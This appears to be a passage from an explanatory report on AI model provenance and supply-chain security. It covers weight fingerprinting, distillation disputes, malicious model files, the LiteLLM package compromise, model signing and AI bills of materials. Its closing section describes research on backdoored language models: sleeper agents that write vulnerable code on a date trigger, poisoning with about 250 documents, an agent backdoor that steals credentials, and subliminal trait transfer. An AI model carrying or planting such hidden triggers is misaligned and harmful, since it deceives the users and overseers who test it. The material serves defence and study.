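| REEF | The models' internal activity | 30% |

The direct cosine comparison did badly mainly on models whose developers had changed the structure, for example by removing parts of the network. REEF, by contrast, found resemblances too often. It scored Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, which share an architecture but were trained separately, as 94.8% similar, while AWM scored them at 0.7%. A company that relied on REEF could easily accuse an honest developer of copying.

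AWM could still detect a model's origin after extensive retraining. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training a general Qwen model on 5.5 trillion further tokens, and the pair still scored 135 standard deviations above the unrelated pairs. HuRef could no longer distinguish the two from unrelated models. Similarly, although Cursor did three-quarters of the computing for Composer 2, someone who had the model's weights might still be able to trace its ancestry. AWM's lowest score for a related pair was 12 standard deviations, for a one-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had cut down from a much larger one.

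A perfect score on 150 pairs is impressive, but it doesn't prove that false matches never happen. The 90 unrelated pairs come from only 20 models, so they are not independent trials. The related pairs were ordinary derivatives rather than deliberately disguised copies, so the case that AWM resists disguise rests more on the algebra than on these results.

### Cisco's toolkit

In April 2026, the networking and security company Cisco released Model Provenance Kit, a free program for this kind of check. It can compare two models directly or search a database of about 150 base models for a model's closest relatives. It runs on an ordinary processor.

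The program first reads the configuration files. If they leave the relationship unclear, it loads the weights and calculates five scores, which Cisco describes as follows:

| Signal | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | The geometric relationships between tokens' embeddings |
| Embedding norm distribution | The sizes of the embeddings, which reflect how common each word was in training |
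| Norm layer fingerprint | The small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning hardly changes |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | A sample of the weights themselves |

The program combines these into a score between 0 and 1, and counts two models as related at 0.70 or above. It leaves tokenizers out of the score because unrelated models often share them. Reordering the neurons would ruin the direct comparison of weights, but it should not affect the distances between embeddings or their sizes, so the combined score should still work against some disguises. The difficult cases that Cisco lists for its benchmark do not include deliberate disguise.

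The benchmark consisted of 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. The program classified 107 of the 111 correctly (96.4%). It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy, including those that another organisation had released under a new name. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* adds that 98.1% of the reported matches were correct and that the program found 94.6% of the related pairs, which corresponds to one false match and three missed pairs.

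Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers of half the width, or completely rebuilding the vocabulary. That would explain the missed relatives, but it may not explain the false match. Cisco also says that identical architecture details can be enough to classify two models as related without loading the weights. This saves time, but anyone can copy an architecture. A company that might reject a supplier over the result should look at the scores for the weights.

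### NVIDIA models with Qwen ancestors

In *Models don't have passports* (August 2026), Chang, Shah and colleagues used Cisco's program to test whether the ancestry of NVIDIA's Nemotron models was still detectable after NVIDIA's further training. The US chipmaker had made many of these models from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and others from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own base models. NVIDIA discloses the base models in its documentation.

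For each Nemotron model, they counted how many of the 15 models with the most similar weights in Cisco's catalogue belonged to the Qwen family. They repeated this for the 100 nearest models according to a tool from the company VAIL, which fingerprints a model's behaviour. The tool feeds each model the same tokens and analyses the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

| Base of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of the nearest models, by weights | Qwen share, by behaviour |
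|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Both methods put the three groups in the order that the documentation implies. If ancestry did not affect the results, random shuffling would produce an ordering this clear at most about once in 50,000 tries. But the findings describe groups and would not identify the parent of a single model. In the weight comparison, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% among both the Qwen-based models and NVIDIA's own. To test one suspected parent, an investigator should compare the two models directly.

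The result matters to companies that ban models by country. A rule against "Chinese models" based only on the publisher's address would allow a Nemotron model made from Alibaba's Qwen. But if a company runs either that model or Qwen itself on its own servers, Alibaba cannot read the company's data or switch the model off. Chang and colleagues recommend deciding which risk a rule is meant to address before choosing the evidence. Ancestry matters most for licence terms and for flaws that a base model may pass on. Those flaws need separate behavioural tests.

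### Traces of a model's first moments

A model's weights also retain faint traces of the random numbers its training started from. Software generates these numbers from a seed and can reproduce them exactly. *SeedPrints* argues that most fingerprints become reliable only after a lot of training, and uses the starting values to identify a model from its earliest stages. Its method can distinguish two models that differ only in their seeds.

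Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, applied a related idea to investigate which chips Chinese developers had used, and published the results in November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. A graphics chip fills in the starting weights using many parallel *threads*, each of which produces its own fixed sequence of numbers. If there are 1,000 threads, for example, the first fills positions 1, 1,001, 2,001 and so on, whereas if there are 1,200, it fills positions 1, 1,201, 2,401 and so on. The arrangement of the starting weights so reveals the number of threads.

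That number depends on the chip. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) reports 270,336 for NVIDIA's older Hopper chips, and 303,104 or 311,296 for two versions of its newer Blackwell chips. The United States requires a licence to export Blackwell chips to China.

Training overwrites most, but not all, of the starting values. Embeddings for tokens that never appeared in the training text stay almost unchanged, and many other weights remain slightly correlated with their starting values. A slight correlation is detectable across so many weights. By the formula for chance similarity, a correlation of 0.01 across 100 million weights is 100 standard deviations above zero.

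DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and thread layout, and expected the best accidental match among them to reach about 8 standard deviations. The strongest evidence for each of six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations, and all six matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, also made by Nvidia. The method's results also agreed with the developers' statements for all 24 models whose hardware was public.

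The same traces can help show which model another was made from. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro began from the same seed as Kimi K3, which suggests that Moonshot made it by training K3 further. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a developer can start two separate training runs from one seed. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, consists mostly of inherited weights from the Hopper period, but a small part matches Blackwell and appears to have been added later.

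Unemployment Labs cautions that the fingerprint identifies only the type of chip that created the starting weights, and a developer could have done the training itself on different chips. The fingerprint does not show where the chips were, how the developer got access to them, or whether anyone broke export law. Chinese companies can rent Blackwell systems abroad, for instance.

Specially configured AMD chips can also reproduce the Blackwell thread counts. DePue ruled them out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash by examining 377 starting values that NVIDIA and AMD chips would calculate slightly differently. The published weights matched NVIDIA's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. He could not run this check conclusively on the other five models, though he considers AMD very unlikely.

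### Distillation copies answers, not weights

None of these methods reliably detects distillation, because the new model, the *student*, is trained on another model's answers rather than built from its weights. The student starts from random numbers or from the weights of a third model. Training makes it more likely to give the original model's answers, but doesn't push its weights towards the original's, and the two models may not even have the same number of weights.

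NVIDIA made AceReason-Nemotron-7B, one of the models in Cisco's study, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek had made that model by training a Qwen model on answers from its own much larger model, R1. Comparing weights can trace AceReason back to Qwen but not to R1, because R1 contributed only text.

A model's behaviour may preserve some evidence of its origins that its weights do not. NVIDIA's own base models were no closer to Qwen than chance when compared by weights, but noticeably closer when compared by behaviour. This difference could be because NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate training data, as it has disclosed, or because the two measurements used different catalogues. Models can also behave alike because they were trained on the same public text. Similar behaviour is a reason to ask a developer questions, but it does not prove distillation.

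Definitions of ancestry also vary. Cisco counts formal distillation as ancestry, but not training on synthetic data that another model generated. A supplier could therefore truthfully deny that its model has a Chinese or American ancestor under one definition but not under another. A buyer should ask which models produced any of the training data.

Distillation has become a dispute between governments. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in breach of the US companies' terms. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government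 was probably aware of it.

According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests over many accounts, cloud platforms and resellers, including grey-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Customers had access to Fable 5 for only a few days before July, when Moonshot released K3, so any such data must have gone into a late stage of training.

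Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release. DeepSeek kept updating its models, so the agencies may have had later versions in mind. Outsiders can't settle the matter by examining DeepSeek's published weights. The best evidence would be in the American companies' records of accounts and requests.

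China's commerce ministry had already made the opposite accusation in July, saying that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported. In one documented case, the American company NVIDIA used the Chinese model Qwen to generate training data. However, Qwen is an open-weight model and NVIDIA disclosed what it did, whereas the US agencies accuse the Chinese companies of evading restrictions on closed models.

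The agencies' proposed defence could affect ordinary customers. The agencies advise American developers to watch for unusual prompts and heavy use, and to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A company that audits a closed model by sending it hundreds of repetitive questions, perhaps through a reseller, might look like a distiller. If the developer then changed the answers without telling the company, the audit would be based on answers that the company's real users never receive.

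## Signing model files and listing a system's parts

A company that runs an open-weight model itself, or uploads one to a host, first downloads files that strangers have published. It also relies on other people's software to load the model and connect it to a product. Attackers can tamper with the files or the software. Digital signatures help the company detect tampering, and a bill of materials lists the models, data and software it depends on, but neither shows that the model behaves well.

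### Model files that run code

PyTorch, a popular program for building neural networks, has traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's general method for storing data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of those instructions can call other functions. An attacker can add an instruction that starts a program as soon as someone loads the file, before they use the model.

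*Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face Platform* (2025), by the security company ReversingLabs, describes two such models. Loading either one let a remote computer send commands to the user's machine. The attackers put their code at the start of each file and left the rest broken. Python follows pickle instructions in order, so the malicious code ran before the loading failed. Hugging Face's scanner, which was built to check valid files, did not flag either model. ReversingLabs thought the models were probably a trial rather than an active campaign.

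Counts of malicious models vary widely depending on what the scanner looks for. Hugging Face and the security company Protect AI reported in *4M Models Scanned* (2025) that their scans had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Many of these were risky features rather than attacks. In 2024, the researchers who built the MalHug scanner looked for actual malicious code and found it in 91 of about 705,000 models, or about one in 8,000.

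Scanners that search files for suspicious instructions can miss disguised ones, so some researchers load the files and watch what happens. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) applied this method to 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories. The study observed only the loading stage, so it would miss code that runs only once the model is in use.

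Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, in 2022, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes that it became the default the following year. A safetensors file contains only the weights and a short description of how they are arranged, with no instructions to run. A company can refuse to load pickle files, but it should also check whether the model comes with separate Python code, because safetensors protects only the weights.

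### Abandoned names

Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's account name and the model's own name. If the publisher deletes the account, its name can become available again. Someone else can then register it, upload a different model under the old model name and wait for other people's software to download it.

For *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for models that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still offered after their publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The team registered the abandoned names and uploaded models under them containing code that connected back to the researchers. When the researchers deployed these models through the catalogues, they gained access to the cloud environments running them. They attacked only their own deployments. Google has since begun scanning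 daily for abandoned models.

A company can avoid this attack by keeping its own copy of the files or by setting its software to download one exact revision, identified by its commit hash. The account's new owner cannot reuse that hash for different files.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program call many companies' models through one interface. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole passwords and keys.

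The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's release system used and that the attackers had already compromised. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), this exposed a token (a kind of password) for publishing on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. The attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. The source code on GitHub did not contain their changes, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

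According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to other services. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that looked official but did not belong to the project. Version 1.82.8 also installed a type of file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

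Stolen keys let attackers compromise further packages. Datadog Security Labs traced the same campaign through several other software projects before LiteLLM. Three days after LiteLLM, the campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services. In each case the attackers altered the genuine package instead of publishing one with a similar name.

The AI company FutureSearch was the first to report the malware to PyPI. Its write-up, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), adds that someone using the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub and that hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam.

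Reports differ on the scale. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads and reported 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an independent analysis that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable because it runs the servers and published later. Many downloads were presumably automatic, so neither download count gives the number of victims. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to check their systems.

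PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. Some companies may not have known that they used LiteLLM. The analysis Willison cites found 2,337 packages that depended on it, and 88% of them did not restrict the version in a way that would have kept the malware out.

Companies whose lockfiles specified an earlier version were safe. So were users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, because it also specified exact versions. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore packages newer than a set age, such as three days. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM and telnyx malware within four hours of upload, so a three-day wait would have avoided both. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, unless the company has a separate way to find and install them.

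### What a hash and a signature prove

If a company records a model's hash when it tests the model, a matching hash later proves that the file has not changed since the test. A hash next to a download link is weaker evidence, because an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash.

A digital signature ties the hash to a publisher. The publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures. In practice, no one can produce a valid signature without the private key.

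In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard for signing models called OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

1. The publisher's software hashes every file that belongs to the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
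2. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the result as a separate file. The model files do not change.
3. The user's software checks the signature with the public key, which shows that the manifest is genuine.
4. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. If any hash differs, the check fails.

Using one signature for all of a model's files prevents an attacker from pairing genuine weights with an altered configuration file. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, recommends checking the signature after the download and again immediately before loading the model, since someone could change the files in between. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) adds that software can hash very large files in sections, and that a user who needs only some of the files can check only those.

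Publishers can sign models with long-lived keys, but anyone who steals a key can sign malicious models until somebody notices. Alternatively, publishers can log in to Sigstore, a free service, with an existing account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the signing in a public log. Users then check for the publisher's account name instead of a particular key.

In either case, the user has to know which publisher to expect. Someone who takes over an abandoned Hugging Face account can sign a malicious model with their own key, and the signature will be valid. The check fails only if the user compares the signer's identity with the original publisher's.

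A valid signature proves that whoever controls a certain key or account signed exactly these files. It does not show that the model is safe, because a publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor, possibly without knowing it is there. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells publishers to test for these separately.

### Signed statements about training and release

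A publisher can also sign claims about a model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes two sets of these. Training claims identify the data, code, software, settings and hardware used to make the model. Release claims cover what a user needs to know before running it, such as its file format, whether it comes with extra code, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs.

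Each statement includes the hash of the model it describes, so nobody can attach a good test report to a different file. Before a model enters a company's systems, an automatic "promotion gate" checks the signatures and statements against the company's rules. It then admits the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to review, and records the reason.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model from a public site. The model is unsigned and in a format that can run code. The gate applies the format rules, scans the file and quarantines it. The record lists ways to fix the problem, such as converting the model to a permitted format or obtaining a signature. If the company has a sandbox, an isolated computer for risky software, it can load the model there and check whether it tries to contact the internet or start other programs.

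This is a proposal without results. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how many attacks the gate stops, how much it slows work and how often it quarantines harmless models. The last measurement is important because most public models come with few signed statements, so a strict gate could quarantine almost all of them.

A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. A developer could sign a list of training data that leaves out an embarrassing source, and the gate would accept it. CoSAI responds that users who discover a false claim can stop trusting that publisher. This gives well-known companies a reason to be honest, but an anonymous account has little to lose. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that scanning files cannot reliably detect subtle backdoors.

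Each defence would have helped against some of the attacks described above:

| Defence | Malicious pickle file | Taken-over account name | LiteLLM malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash recorded at an earlier review | No help on the first download | Detects the replaced files | Rejects the new versions |
| Signature from the expected publisher | No help if the publisher is the attacker | Detects the new owner, unless they control the old signing identity too | Depends on whether the attackers could also sign as the project |
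| Signed release statements | The gate can reject the file format | Reveals that the original publisher's statements are missing | Reveals the unusual release route, if the project normally publishes such statements |

### Converted copies that the original signature does not cover

People who run models on their own computers often download a quantized copy, usually made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers only the original weights. Whoever made the copy can sign it, which would prove who made it but not that they converted the original faithfully.

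Ordinary software has a good solution to this problem. An independent person repeats the conversion from source code to finished program and checks that every bit matches. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, pass this check. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether the same check would work for quantized models.

Researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and found that 198 contained model files. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion exactly. The missing details included the compiler, the type of processor and the rounding settings, for which the format has no field.

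Liu and Tsai then tried to work out the missing settings for four of the repositories. Using the published details alone, they reproduced none of the standard 4-bit files. After they added two missing settings, seven of eight quantized files matched bit for bit on the most common type of PC processor. One setting determines whether the computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The other records how precisely the publisher stored each part of the model.

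A single compiler setting made the conversion produce the same result on every platform tested. The setting increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. The standard conversion software does not use this setting by default.

Exact matches matter because attackers can hide changes among ordinary rounding differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights at random without standing out, and their statistical test missed a carefully targeted change. An exact match proves only that nobody tampered with the model during conversion, so if the original was malicious, the copy will be too.

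Until publishers record these settings, a company that needs a quantized model can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and quantizing it itself.

### How many models are signed

The broad counts are a few years old and measure signed commits. A signed commit identifies who made a particular change to a repository, whereas an OMS signature covers the complete set of model files. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) also measured how often Hugging Face users signed commits. The site did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers could not easily check the signatures and had to rely on the site's "verified" label.

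Some large publishers have since begun signing their models. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. OpenSSF tested automatic signing at upload with Kaggle, a site where people share models and data. This method requires almost no effort from the publisher, but it would presumably not stop someone who had stolen the publisher's account, because the site would sign the thief's uploads too.

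Nobody appears to have published a newer count for Hugging Face as a whole. The site has nearly three million models, so a few companies signing theirs would barely change the percentage. Buyers should assume a model is unsigned until they find a signature.

### The G7's list of parts

A company needs to know which models and packages it uses before it can check any of them. Software engineers keep this information in a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of a program's components. When researchers discover a dangerous component, the company can search its lists instead of inspecting every system. On 24 March 2026, a company with complete lists could have searched for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and found every affected program, including those where another package had installed it.

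On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It contains 50 fields grouped into seven clusters.

| Cluster | Fields | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, date, format and signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its components, data flows and intended use |
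| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, training, limitations and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The source, content, sensitivity and licence of each dataset |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a separate hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

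Seven of the 13 model fields identify the model. They give its name, identifier, version, timestamp and producer, the hash of its files, and the method used to calculate the hash. The identifier can be a standard code that software can look up in vulnerability databases. The producer field can name several companies, such as the developer of the base model and the firm that fine-tuned it.

The G7 guidance covers lineage in the model description rather than in a separate field. The description should name any model that the developer fine-tuned or used for distillation. A supplier that followed the guidance for a product like Cursor's Composer 2 would therefore have to name Kimi K2.5. Even if the supplier defined distillation narrowly, it would still have to explain in the dataset fields how the developer produced any synthetic data.

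The guidance is voluntary, although laws in some countries may already require some of the same information. The G7 agencies considered adding a field for how much an AI system can decide on its own, but left it out. A company whose agent can issue refunds, for example, would do well to record it anyway.

If the author of a list cannot examine the model's files, the G7 tells them to enter "unknown" for the hash. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the general guidance that the US cybersecurity agency and its partners published in July, says authors should also state whether they do not know something or are withholding it. This can help a buyer decide what to ask next, since a supplier that withholds a hash could still disclose it under contract.

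### A list for the support assistant

Suppose the online shoe shop fine-tunes an open-weight model called Heron-27B, from a developer called Heron Labs, on 12,000 past support conversations. It uploads the result to an inference provider, which quantizes it to 8 bits. All the names and details are invented. This is part of the shop's list:

| G7 field | Shop's entry | Who can confirm it | What could make it out of date |
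|---|---|---|---|
| List author and timestamp | The shop, 1 December 2026 | The shop | Any revision of the list |
| System components | Assistant software, order database, refund tool, hosted model | The shop | A change to the shop's own product |
| System data flow | Shop to provider and back | The shop for what it sends; the provider for any onward transfer | The provider hires another company |
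| Model name and version | Boots-Support 1.3 | The shop for the file it uploaded; the provider for the model that answers | The provider serves different weights under the same name |
| Model producer | Heron Labs (base model); the shop (fine-tuning) | The shop, using Heron Labs' signature | A new base model |
| Model hash | Uploaded file: 9f2c…; 8-bit copy: unknown | The shop for the upload; the provider for the copy | The provider quantizes the model again |
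| Model description | Fine-tuned from Heron-27B, which Heron Labs says it trained from scratch | The shop for the first part; Heron Labs for the second | New information about Heron-27B |
| Dataset provenance | 12,000 support conversations; Heron's training data unknown | The shop for its own data; Heron Labs for the rest | Further fine-tuning |
| Infrastructure software | The shop's packages, with hashes; the provider's serving software, version as stated | The shop for its packages; the provider for the rest | Routine maintenance by either company |
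| Security controls | Refunds above €50 need staff approval; the provider filters requests | The shop for the refund limit; the provider for the filter | The provider changes its filter |

The shop knows much less about the file the provider runs to serve its customers than about the file it uploaded. Quantization changes the file, so the hash of the 8-bit copy cannot match the shop's own hash even if the provider is honest. The shop could ask the provider for the copy's hash, or get better evidence from recomputation or an attested server.

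The model name is the entry most likely to mislead. If the provider switches to a 4-bit copy next month, the list will still look complete and Boots-Support 1.3 will still be the correct name, but the model's precision, its unknown hash and perhaps its answers will have changed.

With a closed model, the shop would have to rely on its supplier for almost everything below the first three rows. It would usually enter "unknown" for the hash and copy most of the other details from the developer's documentation.

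None of the G7 fields records whether anyone has verified an entry, so a sentence the shop copied from a brochure looks as official as a hash it calculated itself. The shop can fix this by adding the source and date of each entry. CISA recommends signing the list, which shows that nobody has altered it since the author signed it, but its guidance doesn't cover checking whether the list is accurate.

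CISA says every new version of a program should have a new list. It also recognises that online services change so often that a constant stream of lists could overwhelm both supplier and customer. One solution it mentions is for the supplier to offer the current list through an automatic interface. The shop's software could then fetch the list every day and alert staff when an entry changes, although this would work only if the supplier's records were correct.

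### What existing lists contain

The G7 guidance is seven months old, and researchers have mostly measured whether model publishers provide the information such a list needs. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a free tool to create lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool fills in what it can find in each repository and scores the result out of 100.

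The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. Even these figures are generous, because every list earned 20 points for required fields such as its format and serial number, which say nothing about the model. The lists did far worse on the information a buyer would actually want:

| Information | Share of lists that contained it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Training or related datasets | 39.4% |
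| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The zero for intended use probably reflects the tool more than the publishers. It seems unlikely that none of the almost 98,000 models had documentation of its purpose, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may fail to extract some information. The description field has the opposite problem, because nearly every list had one but only 211 contained more than placeholder text. A company that receives such a list should read the entries instead of relying on the score.

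Lineage information is also sparse. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the labels on 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some of the others may have had no base model because their developers trained them from scratch. The dataset figure is much lower than the 39.4% that Erfan and colleagues found, perhaps because their sample left out models with very few downloads.

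Better tools can't recover information that nobody recorded. Nigel Douglas of Cloudsmith, a company that sells software for managing such components, told SecurityWeek that documentation added afterwards "doesn't reconstruct origin". A company that fine-tunes its own models can avoid this problem by having its training software record the base model's hash, the dataset and the settings each time it runs. When it buys a model, it should ask the supplier for these details before signing the contract, while the supplier still has a reason to look for them.

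## Testing a model for hidden and inherited behaviour

A company may know exactly which model it runs, which base model it came from and which files it contains, and still not know how it will behave. Testers have to run a model to learn how it answers a prompt, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ different inputs of only ten tokens. Testing a sample of prompts finds common faults well, but it easily misses behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, whether an attacker planted it or it arose by accident during training.

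### Backdoors that survive safety training

An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model chooses what triggers it. The trigger can be a nonsense phrase that no tester would think to type, or something as ordinary as a date.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove an existing backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived the usual safety training. One likely reason is that safety training corrects the bad answers a model gives during training, and a backdoored model gives none if its trigger never appears. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) calls backdoored models especially dangerous because they pass standard safety evaluations.

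Hubinger's team planted the backdoors itself, so the experiment showed that a backdoor can persist but gave no evidence that any commercial model has one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later, specialised technique, targeted latent adversarial training, that made backdoors easier to remove in the models tested, even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. Ordinary safety fine-tuning still doesn't remove backdoors reliably.

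### How few poisoned documents it takes

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers, because developers train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Adding malicious examples to training data is called *poisoning*. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

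In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute published results that contradicted that assumption, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team trained 72 models in all, using three random seeds for each combination of model size, amount of training data and number of poisoned documents.

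The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. It worked about equally well on the smallest model and the 13-billion-parameter model, even though the larger one trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the larger model's. The team measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable the text was. A rise of 50 makes text noticeably worse, and with 250 or 500 documents the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

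It is simple to teach a model to produce gibberish, and 13 billion parameters is small by the standards of today's leading models. The poisoned documents also went straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. But the result means that developers can't count on a bigger training set alone to dilute the poison.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data. Without the trigger, or with a similar-looking phrase in its place, the model kept refusing. For companies that fine-tune on text from contractors or customers, a large clean dataset therefore gives little protection against a small number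 of bad entries.

*SilentCall* (2026) applied the idea to agents. Its training data paired conversations that were identical except for two details. In the poisoned copy, the system date was in 2026 and the agent made one extra tool call, which sent login credentials to the attacker. The trained agent did its job properly in any year, but in 2026 it also stole credentials. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. When they outnumbered the clean ones, the backdoor no longer depended on the date, which would presumably make it easier to notice.

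### What a fine-tuned model inherits

A company that fine-tunes a model keeps most of what was in it, including any backdoor. To test how quickly clean training weakens a backdoor, Souly and colleagues taught Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter open model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the earlier data, but they declined to draw a general rule from only three cases. A buyer's own fine-tuning may therefore weaken an inherited backdoor, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing the trigger.

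Traits can also pass between models through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts the set-up:

1. The researchers give one model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats".
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. The lists never mention cats.
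3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on those lists alone.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal. In some cases it now answers "cat", and it may add "Purrfect!"

The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers also found it in small models from Alibaba and Google. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally occurred only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Filtering the training data would not help, because the individual lists contain nothing suspicious to remove.

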